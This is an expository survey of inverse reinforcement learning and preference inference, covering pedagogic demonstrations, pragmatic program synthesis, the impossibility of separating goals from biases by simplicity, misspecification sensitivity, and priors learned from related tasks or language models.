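Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of both, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and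 0.55. Standard IRL assumes that the person does this only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned from a demonstrated path across a grid and then acted on its own. Using 500 randomly drawn reward functions, they compared paths that maximised reward with paths that an algorithm had designed to be instructive. The reward-maximising demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. Instructive paths led to significantly better results on every measure, even though the robot used ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching. However, the algorithm designed these paths using knowledge of the robot's learning algorithm, which few real users would have.

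The robot also did best when it assumed the demonstrator was only moderately reliable. If it assumed perfect behaviour, the demonstrator could not signal which reward function was right among those that shared the same best path.

A demonstrator's most informative action sometimes looks like a waste of time. In a simulated cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits instead of picking an ingredient, because picking one would probably mislead the robot about the recipe. A robot that assumed the person was behaving ordinarily might take the pause for a mistake.

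The demonstrator and the learner also have to agree on what the signals mean. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that there may be more than one stable way to pair actions with interpretations. Shelving the same red mug twice could mean "only this kind" under one pairing and "any mug will do" under another, and either would work if both sides followed it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues similarly argue that pauses and repetitions have special meaning only when the actor and the observer share an understanding that the actor wants to convey something.

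### Examples as messages

In linguistics, pragmatics is the study of how people convey more than the literal meaning of their words. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to programming by example in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*. They started with a "literal listener", which gives equal weight to every program that fits the examples. They then modelled a speaker who gives one example at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to the weight that the literal listener would give to the intended program. Their "pragmatic listener" ranks programs by how likely this speaker would be to give the user's examples.

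They worked through a small case with a row of four cells. The hidden object is a segment of one or more neighbouring cells, and each example reveals whether one cell is occupied. Suppose the speaker first reveals that the second cell is occupied and then that the third is. Four segments fit:

| Cells in the segment | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
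| 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

A speaker who meant all four cells would have had a good reason to reveal one of the ends, so the pragmatic listener gives that segment less weight. (The segments 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 differ because the model takes the order of the examples into account.)

For a test with people, Pu and colleagues built a language that can draw 17,976 patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and plain pebbles on a 7-by-7 grid. Each of 48 participants tried to communicate ten patterns to a literal "robot" and the same ten to a pragmatic one by placing symbols on a blank grid. After each symbol, the robot showed its best guess.

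Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22). A regression on their results estimates the averages at roughly five symbols for the pragmatic robot and eight for the literal one. Most participants (77%) found the pragmatic robot easier to communicate with. Several wrote that they could mark opposite corners of a pattern and it would work out the size, whereas the literal robot needed pebbles outside the pattern to show where the pattern ended.

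This is good evidence that people choose informative examples when they see a guess after each one, but weaker evidence about a user who gives a single example and leaves the system to finish. Pu and colleagues had no data about which patterns people tend to want, so the improvement came from the likelihood, not from a learned prior like the ones used for spreadsheets. In a simulation, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average and a listener with a hand-written prior needed 3.8, but the simulated speaker exactly matched the pragmatic listener's model of the speaker. The method also has to list every program and every possible example in advance, which is impossible for a language as large as Flash Fill's.

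### When circumstances explain the action

The demonstrator's circumstances can also change what an action means. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested this in 2002 with 14-month-old infants, who watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp with her forehead. Her hands were free for some infants, while for others she had pretended to be cold and was holding a blanket around herself with both hands. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a week later, 69% of the infants in the first group tried using their own heads, compared with 21% in the second.

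Gergely, Bekkering and Király concluded that the infants had judged whether the action was rational. On this account, an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while an adult holding a blanket had no better option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability that using the head has an advantage is 0.2. An adult with free hands would use her head with probability 0.9 if it had an advantage and 0.05 if it did not. Seeing her use it then raises the probability of an advantage to 0.82. If her hands are occupied, she has to use her head in either case, so the probability stays at 0.2.

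Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the blanket had distracted the infants. They first replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants imitating the head action when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. In another group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant without using her hands. These infants had more time to notice that her hands were occupied, so the rational account predicts little imitation, but 11 of 15 imitated her. When smiley faces were placed on the table in the hands-free version, 8 of 15 infants imitated her, which did not differ significantly from either original condition.

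Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy an action more readily if it matches how they would move themselves. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, as the adult did when her hands were free. This account would not explain the 11 infants who copied an adult wrapped in a blanket. Heimann and colleagues tested 63 slightly older or younger children in two studies, and neither study found a significant difference between visible and covered hands. But only ten children in the first study saw the adult's hands, and the experimenters gave no sign of why they were using a blanket, so a child may have had no reason to connect the blanket with the head action.

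Heimann and colleagues describe a later experiment that reproduced the original pattern, though it was much weaker when the adult neither spoke to the infant nor looked at them. The researchers who ran it concluded that the infants were responding to signs that somebody was teaching them. The original difference therefore seems to be real under some conditions, but researchers still dispute whether it comes from reasoning about the adult's choices. Whatever the infants were doing, an artificial learner should still discount actions that the circumstances forced, so its model has to include those circumstances, such as the blanket in this case.

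### Mistaking an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher

A learner often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone just doing the task or the reverse. In their example, walking on the pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a person just doing the task is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

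Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the grass being forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement. This probability rises to 2/3 if the robot assumes the person is an ordinary person, and to 1 if it assumes the person is a teacher. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person therefore learns too little, and one that makes the opposite mistake becomes far too confident. If avoiding the grass in a later task required a long detour, the overconfident robot would take it even though there was a 1/3 chance that the grass was allowed.

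Milli and Dragan prove a general result for games in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff U. Let H₀ be an ordinary person and H₁ a teacher. R₀ is the robot that responds best to H₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by assumption, does at least as well with R₀ as an ordinary person does.

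A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will learn from gets a better worst case with R₀, the robot that expects ordinary behaviour. The theorem doesn't imply that R₀ is better on average, and R₁ is the better choice if nearly everyone teaches exactly as the model predicts.

Real teachers, however, did not match the model closely enough for the robot to benefit from expecting teaching. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the paths from the coloured-tile experiment and counted how often each picked the right one of eight reward functions. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with ordinary demonstrators than the other robot did with teachers. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the other robot, though not significantly. It did better than the other robot with simulated teachers who followed the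 model exactly.

Part of the explanation is that people vary. The model of ordinary behaviour was the better fit for 89.7% of the ordinary demonstrators, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulation with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the result with real demonstrators, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

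Predicting people's behaviour more accurately does not always help a robot infer their objectives. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed ordinary behaviour with teaching. It predicted the teachers' actions much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They also constructed an example with two objectives and nine demonstrations, in which one model gives the demonstrations four times the probability that another does but is worse at recovering the objectives. The better predictor gets every frequency right, but six of the nine demonstrations come from one objective while the prior wrongly treats the two as equally likely, and the other model's error happens to compensate.

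A designer can also let the robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations, without assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw many reward functions from the posterior and calculate how far the robot's policy would fall short under each. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when it is, for example, 95% confident that the shortfall is below a limit the user has chosen. If the demonstrations are redundant, the posterior stays broad and the robot asks for more. On a small grid with four features, where a simulated demonstrator showed the best action in randomly chosen situations, the estimated shortfall came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The calculation still uses the noisy-choice rule, so the robot's confidence is justified only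 if its assumption about how reliably the person acts is accurate.

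## Why simplicity cannot separate goals from mistakes

A robot that assumes a person chooses noisily, or is teaching it, needs grounds for that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out both what a person wants and how the person makes decisions by choosing the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour, a rule known as Occam's razor. They argue that this is true even if the learner can predict everything the person will do.

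### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

For example, suppose a path forks, and a walker can either turn towards the gate or walk on to a pond. She turns when she is looking ahead and walks on when she is reading her phone. Most people would say that she wants to reach the gate but misses the turn when she is distracted. At least four other pairs produce the same walks:

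| Planner and reward | Reward when looking ahead (turn, walk on) | Reward when reading (turn, walk on) | What would earn the most reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted planner, reward for the gate | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Always turning |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Exactly what she did |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite of what she did |
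| Negated distracted planner, negated reward for the gate | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always walking on |

The indifferent planner returns her actual policy whatever reward it receives, including zero. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is turning when she looks ahead and walking on when she reads. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for the same actions in the same situations. The last pair relies on the fact that negating both the planner and the reward never changes the behaviour. If we define −p by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R).

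The choice of reward determines how a system designed to help her would act. If it used the reward for the gate, it would warn her about the turn she is about to miss. If it used the reward for whatever she did, it would let her walk on, and if it used the negated reward for the gate, it would steer her to the pond every time.

The construction works for any person. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be the planner that always returns π. Then p(R) = π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

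A system that doesn't know the reward also cannot find a safe policy. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best value achievable under the true reward and the value the policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved about corrupted reward signals. For every policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Suppose a system must choose once between two actions, with rewards of 1 and −1, without knowing which is which. The wrong action has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1, and any other way of choosing does worse under one of the two possible assignments of rewards.

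In Bayesian terms, the trouble lies in the likelihood. The probability of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and it has no value until somebody says how probable each planner is.

### Why short descriptions do not help

The obvious choice for P(p) is a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

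A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of that instruction. In the other direction, a program for π needs only a short addition to become a program for one of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the addition is "ignore the reward and follow π", together with a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, it is a rule that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, together with a loop that finds the highest number. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs as well. If b is the length of the longest addition, then for every compatible pair

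K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

Suppose a person's policy takes a million bits to describe, and a and b are 50 bits each. Then no explanation of her behavior can be more than 100 bits shorter than the explanation that she simply follows that policy and has no goals.

The pair (−p, −R) is also about as short as (p, R), since two minus signs turn one into the other. It may even be unclear which pair has the minus signs. A planner that maximizes total reward when each step earns −1 takes about as long to write as one that minimizes total reward when each step earns 1. But the second description implies that the walker wants to take as many steps as possible and plans so as to take as few as possible.

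Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent planner still scores near the minimum, because it runs no longer than the policy itself. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the zero reward, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that used the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet that requirement.

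### How much the argument proves

The inequality requires a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, which is also a problem for Solomonoff's prior.

A more serious gap is that a degenerate pair can be close to the minimum length without being the shortest. Under a prior of 2^(−ℓ), a difference of only 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The shortest program for the walker's behaviour might itself combine a wish to reach the gate with a tendency to get distracted. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain this program plus their own additions, so they would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would favour the intended pair over each of them.

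Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the intended pair is much more complex than the policy. They call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that the intended pair has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to capture such details for each person. But any accurate program for the policy must reproduce these effects too, so the argument shows only that the pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy.

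Their second argument is better. People disagree about which behaviour is irrational, both across and within cultures, and the same person may answer differently when the questions are reordered. If 1,000 ways of splitting one policy into goals and mistakes were equally defensible, picking one would take about 10 bits beyond those needed to describe the policy. Their third argument, that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one, is weak evidence, since the same was true of much of physics before its laws were found.

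A comparison with physics also suggests that the argument from the degenerate construction may be too strong, because it would count equally against simple physical laws. One can describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a "law" that lists everything that happened, but few scientists distrust simple laws for that reason. The cases differ in that physicists can test their theories by predicting events, whereas the learner here already predicts the person perfectly and still has to decide which parts of the behaviour to serve and which to correct.

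People may not even have a reward function for the shortest program to find. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that human values form a hierarchy, which is lost when they are reduced to a single number, and that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's overall preferences instead of the rewards that helped to produce them. If so, there is even less reason to expect simplicity to favour the intended split. The argument about negation still holds despite all these doubts, because the descriptions of a reward and its opposite differ by only a few symbols, which gives Occam's razor little basis for choosing between them.

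More demonstrations do not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the whole policy, including what the walker would do in parks that do not exist. Potential shaping is different, because watching the same person in a new environment can reduce the ambiguity. A learner with only a few demonstrations does not know the policy, so a preference for simplicity may still help it predict what the person will do next, but it does not tell the learner whether that action is a mistake.

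### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No observation can establish these beliefs. The theorem applies to people too, yet people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share these kinds of assumptions.

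Three assumptions are enough to choose among the five pairs for the walker at the fork. She cares where she ends up, which excludes the zero reward. Reading a phone doesn't change where she wants to go, which excludes both rewards based on what she did. And phones make people miss turns instead of helping them find the right one, which excludes the wish to reach the pond. Assuming that she acts almost optimally would be a poor substitute, because it favours the zero reward and the reward for whatever she did, under which she never makes a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* limits each demonstrator's errors, which has the same weakness.

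The three assumptions about the walker are ordinary knowledge about people and parks, so domain knowledge can supply them. But that knowledge does not come from behaviour alone. Psychologists can show that phones distract people only by giving them a task and assuming they want to do it well. The walker's own testimony has the same limitation. If she says "I missed my turn", her words are also behaviour, and the indifferent planner produces them as easily as her steps. They are evidence only if we assume that people usually mean such remarks.

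Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which domain knowledge might mislead. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he does have them. The two rewards are opposites. Knowing that people play poker for money favours the first explanation. That is right for most games, but wrong here if Alice wants Bob to win.

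Looking inside Alice's head could help in principle. Suppose she were a computer program. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half. An observer could tell them apart by reading the code, but only by assuming that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

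### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

One way to supply a normative assumption is to tell the learner what the person wanted on some occasions. If the walker is reading on ten days when she has an appointment at the gate, and she misses the turn on three of them, the learner can estimate that she misses it with probability 0.3 when reading. Suppose that on another day she wants the gate with probability 0.8 and the pond otherwise, and she walks past the turn while reading. The probability that she wanted the gate then falls to 0.55 for a learner that uses this estimate, but to 0.04 for one that assumes she misses the turn only once in a hundred times.

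Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated demonstrators who moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards close by. Each kind also had a noisy version. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrators' planning by predicting their policies in 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then froze the network and, for 1,000 other tasks, adjusted their estimate of the unknown reward until the network's predictions matched the observed behaviour.

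They also tried a version without known rewards. It started from a network trained on optimal behaviour and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together, so it assumes that people are close to optimal. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plan achieved.

| What the learner assumed | Share of the best possible reward, averaged over 12 demonstrators |
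|---|---|
| Demonstrators are optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrators choose noisily | 79.7% |
| Rewards are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Demonstrators start out close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 2.6% |

The last row gives an experimental example of the impossibility result. The learner in that row also predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62.0% for the learner that had known rewards. The planner and reward it found fitted the behaviour very well together, but the reward was useless by itself.

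Shah and colleagues were more pessimistic about learned planners than the averages suggest, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planning method, the reward earned for an optimal demonstrator rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. This is fair for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact method always did better. But with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact method earned only 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the learned planner, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%.

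Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. They report near-maximum scores on Shah and colleagues' test, and prove that with enough data the method becomes as good as the demonstrations allow. The proof requires the behaviour in training and in use to come from the same source. The demonstrations can then be arbitrarily clumsy, or even be gestures, if the training examples were of the same kind.

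Both methods need someone to label many tasks with their true rewards, so the normative assumptions enter through those labels. An experimenter can set the reward in a game or laboratory task, but it is harder to label what people want from their careers or friendships. People's mistakes on small grids also may not resemble their mistakes in those areas.

### Modelling particular biases

Owain Evans and co-authors took a more direct approach. A designer writes down models of specific biases, and the learner uses Bayesian inference to estimate the person's preferences and biases together. Shah and colleagues describe this approach and its risks. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but later choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A common formula divides a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 0.2, the $110 is worth more a month ahead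 (15.3 against 14.3) but less on the day (91.7 against 100). A fixed discount factor cannot produce this reversal, so a learner without the formula would have to conclude that the person's wishes had changed.

People also differ in whether they foresee their own weakness. A walker on a diet may take a route past a café and give in, or may take a long detour to avoid it. A learner that accounts for temptation can interpret the detour as a precaution, while one that uses the noisy-choice rule would treat it as a sign that the walker dislikes cafés.

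Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a system trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

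*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a narrower weakness, people's tendency to attend to some features of a task and neglect others. The robot requests extra demonstrations in which the person concentrates on the neglected features. In these demonstrations, it treats the person as reliable about those features and less reliable about the rest, and assumes the reward is unchanged. The instruction to concentrate on those features justifies part of this model, but the method still has to tune the two levels of reliability on simulated feedback.

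Some people make mistakes because they are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average regret eventually falls to zero, a system can find the best choice by predicting that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its error about the size of the rewards shrinks. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers might not reveal whether comedies come a close second. Under the stronger assumption that the viewer chooses noisily and that the viewer's own estimates converge to the truth, a system can infer the rewards from how often the viewer makes each choice.

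### How wrong the model may be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that psychology can improve models of behaviour but will never make them fully accurate. Designers therefore need to know how much damage a small error does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determined exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before a learner draws false conclusions about the reward. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of one result, the noisy-choice rule leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often.

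A learner that treats the walker's errors at the fork as random noise with β = 1 can mistake a change in her attention for a change in her wishes. If she misses the turn on 40% of the occasions when she is reading, the learner infers that the gate is worth 0.41 more to her than the pond. If she misses it on 60%, the learner infers that the pond is worth 0.41 more.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. This can happen, for example, when an action is rare. In the park where the way round the lawn takes two extra steps, a walker who crosses the grass once in 1,000 walks appears to put a penalty of 8.9 on it. If habit makes her overlook the shortcut, so that she crosses only once in a billion walks, the penalty appears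 to be 22.7. The two policies differ by less than a thousandth in probability, but a system with the second estimate would take a detour of 20 extra steps on her behalf, when someone with the first penalty would much rather cross the grass.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct tiny biases in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when some nearby reward would explain the demonstrators' behaviour, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as that behaviour allows. These results make research on human behaviour worthwhile,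 but they apply only when the errors are of the kind assumed. They don't cover a distracted walker who misses most of her turns, for example, because her behaviour is too far from that of a noisy walker who wants the gate.

A good fit does not show that the model is right, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If the walker turns on 40% of the occasions when she is reading, rewards of −0.92 for turning and −0.51 for walking on reproduce her behaviour perfectly. This is a probabilistic version of the reward for whatever she did. The paper's method uses domain knowledge, such as the known average outcome of standard medical care, to pick one of the rewards that fit. That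 reward may not be the person's own if they do not choose in the way the model assumes.

Factors that affect behavior but are missing from the model can also end up in the learned reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that a learned reward can include people's beliefs and constraints. A commuter who takes the bus because she has never heard of the new train line will appear to dislike trains, and a planner who relies on the reward learned from her choices might cancel the line she would have used.

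## Priors learned from other tasks and from language models

Designers have mostly written the background knowledge themselves, as a list of features, a distribution over rewards or a model of one particular bias. This takes expertise, and the designer has to repeat much of the work for every new field. A system can instead learn a prior from demonstrations of other tasks, or take one from a language model, whose training text contains a great deal about what people do and why.

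### A starting point learned from many tasks

A home robot will face many different tasks, but in nearly all of them it should avoid the furniture and keep a reasonable distance from people. An IRL method without prior knowledge has to relearn this from each new handful of demonstrations. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

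Their reward function is a neural network that takes an image of the situation and returns a number. Write θ for all the adjustable values inside the network. For each training task, the method divides the demonstrations into two groups. Starting from θ, it takes a small step that makes the first group more probable under maximum entropy IRL:

φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

L(θ) measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the fit worsens fastest, and α sets the step size. The method then changes θ so that the adjusted reward φ better explains the second group across all the training tasks. θ therefore doesn't have to be a good reward for any task, as long as a few demonstrations turn it into one. In a test in simulated houses, an agent using θ without any adjustment completed only 21% of new tasks.

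Taking only a few steps acts as a prior. Suppose that, in the park, the learned starting point is a grass cost of 5, a new walker's single demonstration fits best with a cost of 12, and each step covers 30% of the remaining distance. One step gives an estimate of 7.1, two give 8.6, and twenty give almost exactly 12. Xu and colleagues explain that, when L is quadratic, stopping early gives the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. For a deep network this is only a coarse approximation, so nobody can write down the exact prior.

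In the house experiment, the robot had to go to an object or room, or fetch an object and carry it somewhere. It trained on 1,004 tasks and then received five demonstrations of each new task.

| Success rate | Fetch and carry, familiar houses | Go somewhere, familiar houses | Fetch and carry, new houses | Go somewhere, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task learned from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
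| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Meta-learning | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement is on the harder tasks. (The paper gives an overall rate of 77.3% for meta-learning in familiar houses, against 65.4% from scratch. But the first figure doesn't follow from the two rates in the table. With the mix of tasks that the other rows imply, it would be about 72%.)

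Ordinary pre-training finds one reward that suits all the earlier tasks on average, then adjusts it to the new task. This method did worse than ignoring the earlier tasks. Earlier tasks help only if the system learns the right information from them, and an average of many people's objectives may be a poor starting point.

The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. A second experiment relaxed this assumption slightly. In each task, the traveller had to reach one of three pictures on a map with different kinds of terrain and avoid the other two. The meta-learned reward also worked with pictures that had not appeared in training, and learning from scratch needed about 20 demonstrations to match it. But every task still had one goal and two obstacles. If somebody wanted to visit all three pictures, the prior would bias the estimate, and a few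 demonstrations might not be enough to correct it.

### Proposing hypotheses in words

A designer who doesn't have a thousand related tasks can get a prior from a language model instead. The model can propose the candidate objectives and supply their prior probabilities for Bayes' rule.

Kevin Ellis used language models mainly for the first part in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023). One of his tests was a game in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong with them. Suppose the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64. A language model suggests several concepts in ordinary English and translates each into a short program that checks whether a number belongs. The computer runs the programs on the examples, discards concepts that exclude any of them, and weights the rest by prior and likelihood. If the examples are random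 draws, the size principle gives a concept covering k numbers a likelihood of 1/k⁴. Invented priors give the following result.

| Proposed concept | Numbers covered | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.600 | 0.001 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 7 | 0.199 | 0.990 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The program for multiples of eight fails because it rejects 2. "Even numbers" is unlikely because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two. The last concept fits the examples slightly better than the third, and only its lower prior makes it less probable. Ellis fitted this prior to people's judgements rather than taking it straight from the language model, and this brought the system's answers closer to people's.

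*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler check on puzzles from ARC, a test in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A language model writes several rules in words and turns them into Python programs, and the method keeps the programs that reproduce the example grids. This solved 30% of 100 puzzles, compared with 17% when the model gave the answer directly. A pass-or-fail check works well here because a wrong program is unlikely to reproduce several whole grids by luck, but the check would be far weaker if the only example were one completed row of a spreadsheet.

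In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and Ellis tested whether language models had solved programming by example, using problems on lists, text editing and drawing programs. Models without special training did poorly, though that result is probably out of date. Models trained on many automatically generated problems did much better, as long as the test problems resembled the training ones. On other problems their performance fell, and further training on unsolved problems from the new source recovered part of the loss. Xu and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Li and Ellis's models have it even though they can write any program, because they rarely write unfamiliar ones.

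### Checking proposals with a planner

When the demonstration is a sequence of actions, running a candidate goal means planning actions to achieve it. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) does this for a robot arm that learns from one to three demonstrations. Each candidate is a Python program that reads the list of objects in a scene and returns goals, the order in which to achieve them, and any constraints. The program can refer to "the largest triangle" as well as to a particular block, so it also applies to scenes with other objects.

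Suppose somebody shows a robot how to put a mug on a coaster while keeping the mug upright. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives a reconstruction of the scene and writes several programs, which might express the goals "put the mug down", "put the mug on the coaster", "put the mug on the coaster without tipping it" and "put the mug on the tray". The mug never reached the tray, so the system rejects the last program immediately.

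For the other three, planning software finds ways a sensible person could have achieved the goal, including ones the demonstrator didn't use. A program scores badly if the person ignored a much easier way of doing what it describes. The scoring applies the noisy-choice rule twice, once to the overall plan and once to the movements that carry it out. A plan counts as easy if there are many low-effort ways to execute it, so a plan that works only with one particular grip gets little credit.

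The system also estimates how much each condition narrows the possibilities. If only one in ten of the efficient ways to put the mug on the coaster happens to keep it upright, the program that requires this gains a factor of ten over the one that doesn't. This applies the size principle to movements instead of objects. The vision-language model then receives the scores and the reasons for any failures, and writes a revised set of programs. After the last round, the robot uses the program with the highest score.

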